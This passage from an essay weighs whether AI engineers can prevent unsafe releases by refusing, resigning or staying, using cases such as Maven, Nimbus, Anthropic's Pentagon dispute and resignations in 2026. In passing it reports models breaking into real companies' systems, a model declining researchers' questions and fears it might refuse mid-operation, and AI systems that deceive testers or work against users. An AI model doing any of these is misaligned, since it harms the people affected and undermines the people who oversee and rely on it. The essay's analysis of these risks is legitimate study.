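Most of the benefit of refusing comes from delaying the release, and very little from cancelling it. A manager who told the engineer that she could not stop the release would be right 99% of the time, but her refusal could still help because a later release might be safer. The delay has to be long enough for somebody to use it to make the release safer. If the replacement already knows the system and can start the same afternoon, nearly all of this benefit disappears.

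The example leaves out several things Glover would have included. The engineer might go on to do useful safety research, or her refusal might prompt a colleague to look at the model more closely. The example also leaves out what she loses by refusing and any duty not to take part. No one can measure the probabilities involved accurately, but an engineer could make rough estimates from how long her team took to fill its last vacancy and whether earlier delays led anyone to find a serious fault. She should be suspicious of estimates that favour the choice she already preferred.

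### Engineers who reason alike

The engineer's replacement may have read the same test results and have the same worries. The replacement might refuse too, so the engineer may be wrong to treat that decision as fixed when she judges whether her own refusal would make a difference. Perhaps she should ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does made the same choice.

Two identical calculators in separate rooms will give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Some philosophers think people who reason alike are in a similar position. If the engineer decides to refuse, that is evidence that people who reason like her will refuse too. If she goes along because she assumes someone else would do the work anyway, they will probably do the same, and their shared reasoning will make the assumption true. On this view, she should choose as though she were deciding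 for all of them. The question Lyons examined asks her to imagine that everyone will act as she does, whereas this view considers only people whose decisions really are linked to hers.

Suppose that, because of this link, her refusal in the invented example raises the chance that her post stays empty from 5% to 50%. The chance of cancellation is then 10%, which prevents one expected death, and delay prevents another 0.25. A replacement as careless as before adds only 0.5, because half the time nobody replaces her. Overall, refusing now prevents 0.75 expected deaths, whereas before it added 0.375.

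Philosophers disagree over whether to count such links. Many hold that people should consider only what their choices cause. The engineer's private decision does not cause a stranger to refuse, so on this view she should still use a probability of 5%. The dispute matters less if her replacement hears about her refusal and is moved by it, since everyone agrees that ordinary influence counts.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he considers whether correlated choices mean that Anthropic should stop building frontier AI even if its competitors do not. If the race harms all the competitors, each might follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously, but he replies that some current and potential competitors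 say they will "charge ahead regardless" of what anyone else does. Their decisions are not linked to Anthropic's in the right way, so Anthropic cannot treat its own choice as a choice for them too.

The same reply is even more damaging in the case of a single engineer. The company needs only one person to fill the post, so a hundred like-minded refusals achieve little if it can find one qualified person who thinks the danger is imaginary. Companies are likely to look for such a person after a refusal, much as the laboratory had George's zealous rival next in line. Even if engineers' reasoning is closely correlated across the profession, it may not correlate with that of the person who gets the job. The argument is stronger where very few people have the skill and most of them share the engineer's concerns.

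### When companies make the argument

Companies make the no-difference claim about their rivals. An executive may say, as O'Callahan's colleagues did, that somebody else would do the work anyway and do it worse. Carlsmith holds that the benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justifications rest on the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway. He applies this judgement to Anthropic too. He was about to join the company, so he had a personal interest in accepting the argument, but he still put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits.

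Anthropic revised a well-known safety promise on similar grounds. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in those circumstances.

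Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", according to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026). Mentat adds that any pause now depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leadership. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

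The earlier promise was weaker than many people had thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company had let people believe it was committing itself to pause even if others did not. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, and in 2026 it changed the policy for that reason.

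Anthropic claims that if it stopped, the work would go to people who would do it worse, as with the careless replacement in the worked example. This could be right, since people may be in more danger if a company with good safeguards stops and its customers move to one with poor safeguards. But the argument needs evidence about the rivals, because each company may believe that it is the careful one, and at least some of them must be wrong.

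A rival company is also a less exact substitute than a replacement engineer. The new engineer finishes the same model, perhaps a few weeks late, while a rival builds a different model on its own schedule, with its own money and staff. A pause by one of the leading companies could therefore delay the most dangerous systems even if nobody else stopped. Each new model also pressures rivals to release theirs sooner, so a company that cites the pace of the race is partly responsible for that pace. Carlsmith counts this pressure as a real harm of Anthropic's existence, although he thinks the good that Anthropic can do probably outweighs it.

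Competition may be a reason to keep building powerful models, but it does not follow that a company may skip a safety test that takes four days. An executive who uses the competition argument to defend a particular release should be able to explain what a rival would do in those four days that would be worse than the risk of skipping the test. Carlsmith himself warns that people can use the argument badly, for example when they really want "to be part of the action". He adds that Anthropic should watch the extra risk its own work creates, and that a time may come when it should drop out of the race even if no other company does.

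### Can everyone point to someone else?

An engineer can excuse herself by pointing to her replacement, her company by pointing to a rival, and a government that declines to restrain the company by pointing to another country. If every excuse succeeds, a disaster could follow from decisions that were each justified. Parfit's later view allows for this. He holds that several people can act wrongly together even though each does the best he can given what the others do, and if each is blameless, no one can be blamed for what they do together.

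Other industries face the same problem. Venkatesh cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young's work on clothing factories. A manufacturer who improves working conditions may lose orders to a harsher competitor, and a multinational that pays its suppliers more may lose customers. Everyone in the supply chain can say that behaving well alone would leave the workers no better off. Venkatesh suggests that the solution may have to be political and collective, as in Young's account, because no single firm can change the terms on which they all compete.

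But an engineer cannot use her company's excuse as her own, because a rival's plans do not determine who would replace her. If those plans mean that releasing her company's model would make the world safer overall, the release could be justified, and she would have much less reason to refuse. If that argument fails, she has to defend her own part by what would happen in her own team if she refused.

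Someone who sincerely says "I would stop if the others did" has a reason to want an agreement that stops everyone. Carlsmith draws this conclusion for Anthropic, which he thinks should be ready to support and join efforts to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. A company that blames its rivals for the race while lobbying against rules that would bind them all is helping to preserve its own excuse. An engineer who says she would refuse if her colleagues did has a reason to ask them whether they would, which is much easier than getting rival companies to agree.

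## Have refusals by engineers stopped or changed deployments?

The realism argument starts from the claim that engineers lack the power to stop an unsafe deployment. Staff at technology companies have tested that claim several times since 2018, mostly over military contracts. Large groups have made employers drop projects, and at OpenAI they helped force the return of a dismissed chief executive. But customers often found another supplier, and Google later resumed the kind of work it had given up. Cases in which one engineer stopped a release by resigning are much harder to find.

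### Google's military contracts

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. The public learned in March 2018 that Google was supplying some of the technology. As Belfield recounted in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the project in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. About a dozen people had resigned by then. Google also published AI principles that month, promising not to build AI for weapons.

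The signatories made up fewer than 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, and they could sign and keep working. But the press was following the dispute closely, and machine learning specialists were scarce. Google could also leave Maven easily, because it only had to let the contract run out in 2019.

Earlier that year, nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that separates one customer's systems from everyone else's. Their managers postponed the feature, even though Google needed it to win sensitive military work. Google was surely large enough to find nine other people, so the managers may have been more worried about a wider revolt than about the lost labour. Google now sells an air-gapped cloud to governments.

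The military continued Maven without Google. Palantir, an American data-analysis software company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. Belfield also lists Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud contract. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it might have lost the bid anyway. In 2022 Google won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI.

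The refusals of 2018 led Google to leave Maven, but the promise about weapons that it made at the time lasted less than seven years. Google removed it from its principles in February 2025. It later signed the Pentagon deal despite a petition organised by Alex Turner, who resigned over the deal. According to NDTV, Google says it still opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments are not binding.

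A delay of that length could still be valuable if people used it to make the technology safer or pass laws about it. There is little sign that this happened with Maven. Belfield thought in 2020 that activists had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed Pentagon contracts since then.

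Staff had a more lasting success with Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly developing for China. After the news came out in August 2018, employees wrote another open letter, and Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned. Google told American senators in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Politicians had also attacked the plan, so staff cannot take all the credit. Dragonfly was Google's own product, so there was no customer who could take the work to Palantir when Google stopped.

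### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and he still runs the company.

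The OpenAI staff wanted their chief executive back; they were not refusing to deploy an unsafe system. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt, and investors were pressing the board too. Even so, it is hard to argue after this that AI engineers have no power, because OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff in a week. Each employee could sign at little risk because nearly everyone else was signing and another job was waiting. Few engineers who object to a release will have either advantage. The staff also used their power against the only body that could overrule the chief executive, so collective power does not always make a company more cautious.

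### Israeli contracts at Google and Microsoft

Google and Amazon have sold cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Some Google employees campaigned against it for years. Lazare's *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that hundreds of protesters gathered outside Google's San Francisco offices in December 2023. In April 2024, employees staged sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people, some of whom said they were only bystanders, and kept the contract.

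At Microsoft, a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service, organised petitions, disruptions and sit-ins. Microsoft dismissed several participants, including Joe Lopez, an engineer who had interrupted the chief executive's keynote speech in May 2025. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in an email that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defence ministry (quoted in The Nation, 2025). Israeli intelligence officers had been able to store and replay Palestinians' phone calls. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or roughly 200 million hours of audio.

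Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) credits the campaign with a direct victory, but also says that a Guardian investigation into the surveillance prompted the decision. Staff had protested for over a year without this result, and Microsoft acted within two months of the investigation, so the protests were probably not enough by themselves. They may have made it harder for managers to wait for the story to fade. The Guardian also relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, so the people who disclosed information contributed as well as those who protested.

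Microsoft did not end all its work for the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If it did, Microsoft's decision ended the company's complicity but may have reduced surveillance only while the move disrupted the unit's work.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

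In 2026, Anthropic itself refused the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed in February, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

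OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same uses. Critics, including some of its own staff, doubted that the wording was strong enough. A few days later, Altman admitted that the company had rushed and added more explicit limits on the surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March, objecting that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy. OpenAI kept the contract. Her resignation came after the changes, so it cannot have caused them, though the wider criticism from staff may have contributed.

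On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This barred its products from Pentagon contracts, including work by other companies. In August, a federal court in California struck down one of the declarations as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. By 13 November, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

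The ruling makes refusal riskier for other suppliers, because a company that reserves the right to refuse some uses may lose all of the Pentagon's business. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority was persuaded by evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, even though the supplier meant no harm.

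Anthropic's refusal prevented the Pentagon from using Claude on the terms it wanted, but did not leave it without a model. The government kept using Claude after the declaration, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the Pentagon gave itself until 30 September to stop. The dispute may also have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without any written limits. That would be an effect on deployment, but only people in the negotiations could say whether OpenAI would have asked for the limits anyway.

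### The resignations of 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs.

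Within about a week, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai said they had left Google DeepMind's safety team. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Engels had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and had joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Chughtai called on companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open about their work, according to DNA India (2026). O'Callahan resigned from Google DeepMind later that month.

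David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic in October why he had left. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup and slow planning that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster at a nuclear power plant. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he had also helped oversee OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and had written several of its safety reports.

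In the press accounts, these researchers object to the direction or pace of development, and none describes refusing to prepare a particular release. Coxon did stop doing work that helps build models. Engels, Chughtai and Robinson worked on safety, so their departures took little from the teams that make models more capable. If those departures slowed anything, it was more likely through the attention they attracted.

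Far more people signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which circulated among employees of several companies in July. Nolan describes it as a call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story, counts nearly 1,400 signatories and says they urged the US government to regulate AI. The signatories objected but could keep building the next model while they waited for an answer.

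By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training, and Nolan attributes this partly to concern among staff. But their models had also broken into real companies' systems, and both were investigating how. They would have had good reason to pause even if nobody had signed a letter. OpenAI's pause was also limited, because on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

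On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a global slowdown, and Altman supported him. Coxon may have influenced the timing. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after his post and rose further when the chief executives spoke. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not need a junior researcher to alert them to the danger. Amodei had warned in a February interview that something would go wrong with somebody's AI system, and Pachocki had published his own warning at about the same time as Coxon.

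The order of the announcements can also mislead. Engels posted after Coxon and seemed to be part of a wave that Coxon had started, but Engels had left Google three weeks earlier. OpenAI dropped a planned launch in the week that Robinson's essay appeared, but Constantin reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which is enough to explain the decision.

To show that a resignation changed a decision, one must know what managers intended before it. The Rogers Commission could reconstruct the Challenger decision because it took testimony from the people involved. Nobody has taken such testimony about the AI companies' decisions in 2026. Comparing a company whose staff resigned with a similar one whose staff did not would help, but the leading companies all faced the same hacking scandals, public alarm and competition in the same few months. OpenAI and Anthropic were also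 preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to look careful and to keep launching products.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models after the resignations. By about 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released new GPT-6.2 models, according to Zvi's blog post *AI #195*. The post also mentions OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators", and in September Amodei had proposed giving independent auditors the same access as employees. So outside scrutiny of the companies seems to have increased a little, and the resignations may have contributed to that. They may also have delayed a release by a few weeks without any outsider noticing, so the continued launches do not prove that the resignations had no effect.

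### Studies of refusal and abandoned systems

Researchers have tried to look beyond single cases, but none of their studies measures how often refusal works. Belfield, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed activism by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019. He described prominent examples rather than a random sample, and explained them using existing theories about expert groups and workplace bargaining.

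Belfield concluded that success had depended on a shared culture and on the shortage of people with AI skills. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggests strong demand for them. Employers that sell to the public also have more to fear from a scandal. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because they were scarce. In one of his examples from outside the technology companies, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, in April 2018 over a joint project with an arms maker. The university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

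His analysis explains Maven well, but he wrote it when staff were winning. It also includes a warning from two Google employees that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google has since returned to military work, which suggests they were right.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) draws on a March 2025 search of an archive of American newspapers for reports on staff at Google and Microsoft. The search found 11,859 articles. Two people selected 1,201 by title, read them in full and kept 154, which described 153 separate actions going back to the late 1980s. Leaks to the press and passive internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, at 28%. Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted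 for 14%. Most of the activism reported was therefore not about unsafe or immoral products, and much of it was not refusal.

Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer because employers retaliate more and sign contracts that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from staff. This fits the contrast between Maven and Nimbus. But the study counts actions and does not record what share succeeded, so it cannot show whether successes declined, or by how much. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, which might mean that fewer people protested afterwards or that newspapers covered protests less.

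The study also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 tactics, and five of them completed the full exercise. In general, they thought riskier tactics had more impact (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match). They rated quitting as one of the riskiest kinds of action but placed it in the lower half for impact. They thought quitting in protest was much more effective than leaving quietly and only slightly riskier. These are the impressions of a few activists, and Abdalla openly aims to help activists win and favours more confrontational tactics. Still, people who have risked their jobs have no obvious motive to play down what quitting achieves.

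In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organisations abandon AI systems. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems abandoned between 2016 and 2025. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these decisions, feedback from groups such as users, campaigners and journalists to about half, and legal worries to about two-fifths. However, 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them, so the pressure usually came too late to prevent deployment.

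They also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI, and received 28 usable responses. These described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned but did not. Respondents cited technical problems, such as poor data, in 14 of these 17 cases, a shortage of money, skills or time in 9, and ethical concerns in only 3. All three systems with ethical concerns were abandoned, but each had other problems too. The sample is tiny, and people may prefer to say that a project failed for technical reasons. Still, the results suggest that an engineer who wants to stop a system should also point out that it is expensive or does not work, if that is true.

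Abandonment is often temporary. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the system had come back or had never been fully withdrawn. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. An engineer who has stopped a system may have to object again when somebody revives it.

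### When refusal works

The cases with an identifiable project differ in how easily the company could withdraw and whether a customer could go elsewhere.

| Project | How easily the company could withdraw | Who else could do the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Easily, when the contract expired | Palantir and others | Continued without Google |
| Dragonfly | Easily, before launch | Nobody else could release Google's product | Ended |
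| Nimbus | With difficulty, during a long contract | Amazon, already a supplier | Continued with Google |
| Israeli surveillance data | Fairly easily, by disabling some services | Amazon, according to the Guardian | Microsoft's part ended |
| Claude at the Pentagon | At great commercial cost | OpenAI | Pentagon turned to OpenAI |

Large numbers help. Abdalla points out that replacing two protesting workers is trivial but replacing 2,000 is much harder. However, the share of essential workers who refuse matters more than the total number who protest. A refusal by nine engineers postponed the air gap at Google, while the company ignored far bigger protests over Nimbus.

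A group's strength also depends on how scarce its members' skills are. Belfield's explanation was about AI specialists in 2020, and it may not remain true. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, a company will need fewer people to carry on after a refusal, and staff will lose some of the power that Hassabis described. But if only a few people understand a critical system, they might become even harder to replace.

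Timing affects what the employer has to give up. Google could let the Maven contract expire and end Dragonfly before it had any users, but Nimbus was already a signed multiyear contract. Engineers therefore have a better chance of stopping or changing a deployment before the company commits to a customer or announces a launch date, though they may know less about the danger then. By the time the tests are finished, the release may need little more work from them.

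Publicity seems to have mattered in every case where a company dropped military or surveillance work under pressure from its staff. It adds pressure from customers, politicians and journalists, whom managers cannot fire. But it works best when it exposes a specific, embarrassing fact, such as the recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Coxon's warning about superintelligence reached an enormous audience but did not identify a product that Anthropic could withdraw.

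A customer with other suppliers can undo most of what a refusal achieves, as the Pentagon did twice. The release of a frontier model is more like Dragonfly than Maven in this respect, because the company is launching its own product and no customer can hand that model to another developer. A rival might release something equally dangerous, but it would have to build it first. An engineer who wants to prevent a particular release may therefore have a better chance than the Maven protesters had of stopping the drone programme.

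These comparisons rest on a few famous cases, which are a biased sample. Newspapers report refusals that are large, dramatic or successful, and rarely hear of an engineer who turned down a task and was quickly replaced. They also miss quiet successes, such as the hospital software engineer in Widder's study whose managers reconsidered a rushed update. Abdalla found that only about 40% of the actions in his newspaper sample overlapped with those in another database of protests at technology companies. The same bias shows in Chappidi and Singh's results, where ethical concerns appear in 89% of the abandoned systems in a public database of controversies but only 18% of the cases that practitioners described.

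Refusal could therefore look more or less effective than it is, because some cases go unreported. The known cases show that engineers sometimes have power, since Google's staff changed what the company did. But those cases are a poor guide to whether a particular engineer's refusal will work. She can judge that better by finding out who else can do her job, how close the release is and whether her colleagues would join her.

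## Can a worried engineer do more good by staying?

An engineer who resigns over an unsafe model can no longer run its safety tests or argue with the people who set the release date. If she would have made the model safer, her resignation leaves the public worse off. This case for staying is the most constructive version of the realism argument, because it asks engineers to use the influence they have. It also deserves some suspicion, because most employees would prefer to stay anyway.

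### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith defended this view in November 2025, in the essay that put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he could devise was to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. People would have little experience with those systems and would struggle to check their work, and some of the systems might be working against the people using them. He thought everyone who joins Anthropic should face the fact that the company might help cause human extinction.

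He joined because he thought that helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do. He himself raised an objection to the importance of this work, which was that it may be easy to write down that an AI must not seize power and much harder to build one that obeys. He gave the objection some weight, but replied that even an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were flawed.

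Carlsmith considered Anthropic's effect on the world separately from his own. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. But he did not think this settled whether he should work there. By default, an employee adds to whatever her organisation is doing, so if it does harm overall, she should expect to do harm too, unless her own work does enough to counteract that harm. For example, a chemist at a tobacco company who publishes proof that cigarettes cause cancer may save lives, even though the company's accountants help it to sell them. Similarly, the good a company does overall does not justify every job in it.

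Carlsmith recognised that good results would not prove that the job is morally permissible. On that question, he relied on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, are right to work at AI companies. An intuition about one's friends is weak evidence, but Hubinger did at least use his position the following year to publicly support parts of Jacob Coxon's criticism.

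Carlsmith admitted that working at Anthropic could bias him. His colleagues might change his mind for bad reasons, and his salary and shares might make him reluctant to harm the business. He planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. If he could not write as much as he wanted for the public, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He would also leave if he came to think joining had been a mistake, but he thought he was more likely to leave for better work elsewhere.

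These are sensible precautions, but Carlsmith set no date for reviewing his decision and named no action by Anthropic that would make him resign. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but he did not specify in the essay what conditions would make that a good idea, and a reader asked about them in the comments.

### The case against joining or staying

Another commenter thought that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that Carlsmith was straining to defend taking the job. Someone else answered that he had simply weighed the arguments differently. One can consistently think that a company is dangerous and that it therefore needs careful people. But the critic also suggested that Carlsmith could work for an international treaty on AI, as a lobbyist or diplomat. That is a stronger criticism, because a job inside has to be better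 than the best job outside, and Carlsmith chose not to explain how he made that comparison.

Critics also worry that respected safety researchers make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith accepted that his move would signal some approval of Anthropic, and he wrote the essay partly to show how limited that approval was. The essay helps only with people who read it, and many more will hear only that a well-known critic of AI development has joined. He also conceded that Anthropic already employs so many safety specialists that they may think too alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and that he was adding to the problem.

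Joe Rogero, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, made a longer case against these jobs in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (June 2025). He wrote that his answer to anyone thinking of joining a frontier AI company is always "No". He argued that such companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that staff who hope to change this must do four difficult things: gain a position of influence, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to matter. In his view, people had already tried this and failed because of the incentives.

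Some employees say they will stay quiet until the danger becomes acute, then blow the whistle. Rogero doubted that this would work. Companies will probably show their most sensitive results only to senior staff and are likely to sideline anyone who has already raised an alarm. There may also be no event that everyone recognises as the moment to speak, so the employee may keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late.

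He also examined the claim that a careful engineer should take the job because somebody worse would otherwise do it. According to Rogero, this requires three assumptions:

1. She will not make AI more powerful any faster than the other candidate would.
2. She will make it safer than the other candidate would.
3. She has no better way to reduce the danger from outside.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because the engineer has to be ordinary at improving the model but unusually good at making it safer. Someone hired only to do safety research might meet both. Someone hired to make training more efficient who hopes to influence safety in meetings is much less likely to.

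Carlsmith and Rogero largely agree about how dangerous the technology is and how poor the plans are, but they disagree about whether safety work inside these companies makes enough difference to outweigh the help it gives them. Rogero thought it was clear that nobody joining now could slow the development of superhuman AI from within. The evidence since then is mixed. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, which suggests that insiders can have influence when they act together. But Rogero was writing about individual newcomers, and his argument applies less strongly to engineers who already have seniority and access, though he still advised them to move.

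*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more favourable. It concludes that such a job is the best option for some people and extremely harmful for others. 80,000 Hours does not speak for any AI company, but it discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. That funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Carlsmith's former employer.

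### Exit and voice

Both sides of this argument use ideas from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means speaking up to try to put it right.

Hirschman studied why Nigeria's railways performed so badly even though they had to compete with lorries. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the businesses that shipped freight were the customers most likely to complain, and they quickly switched to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers did not much mind the lost revenue. The remaining customers complained less, and the service stayed poor. Hirschman wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave.

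The same could happen to a safety team. Suppose four people on a team of twelve are willing to object to a release. If the two most worried resign, the team loses a sixth of its staff but half of its objectors. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, adds that managers may be glad to see troublesome people go, and that they can't learn from a departure alone why the person left. An engineer who resigns can at least explain her reasons.

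Unlike the Nigerian railways, AI companies compete hard for staff. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this gives employees power. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. A manager takes a greater risk in ignoring an engineer's objection if he thinks she might resign. He is more likely to think so if he has seen others leave, so the people who stay may owe some of their influence to colleagues who have left.

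This kind of power is limited by how much the company wants to keep the person. Executives may fear losing a researcher who makes their models more capable, but be relieved to lose a tester who keeps delaying launches. So the employees whose threats to leave are most effective may be those whose ordinary work adds most to the danger.

Loyalty, the third idea in Hirschman's title, makes people slower to leave. Labaree (2021), in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, explains that this gives an organisation time to correct itself and its members more reason to speak up. Loyalty does little good if they stay and say nothing. Hirschman noted the "extreme reluctance" of American officials to resign in protest at policies they opposed. An engineer could easily develop the same habit, since there is always another release she might hope to influence.

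Leaving can also be a way of speaking up. Hirschman thought that a spectacular exit comes closer to voice than a quiet one. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he said he had planned to write about his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to speak sooner. Benton and Carlsmith had similar fears about the same company but made opposite choices. Benton can now criticise any AI company without worrying about his employer's profits, but he has given up his place in Anthropic's internal discussions.

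### Safety research, capability work and release approval

An engineer has the strongest case for staying if her main job is to reduce the danger. 80,000 Hours argues that such work can do good even at a company that makes the world less safe overall. She may have access to better models, more computing power and more knowledgeable collaborators there than elsewhere.

The main objection is that safety research often helps a company build and sell more powerful models. Rogero and 80,000 Hours both cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. This made models easier to control, but it also helped turn them into popular chatbots. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives this overlap as one reason to expect safety researchers at the leading companies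 to do more harm than good. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces risk, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does. A published study of how models deceive their testers could help regulators and other developers, whereas a technique that mainly makes a chatbot more agreeable is closer to product development.

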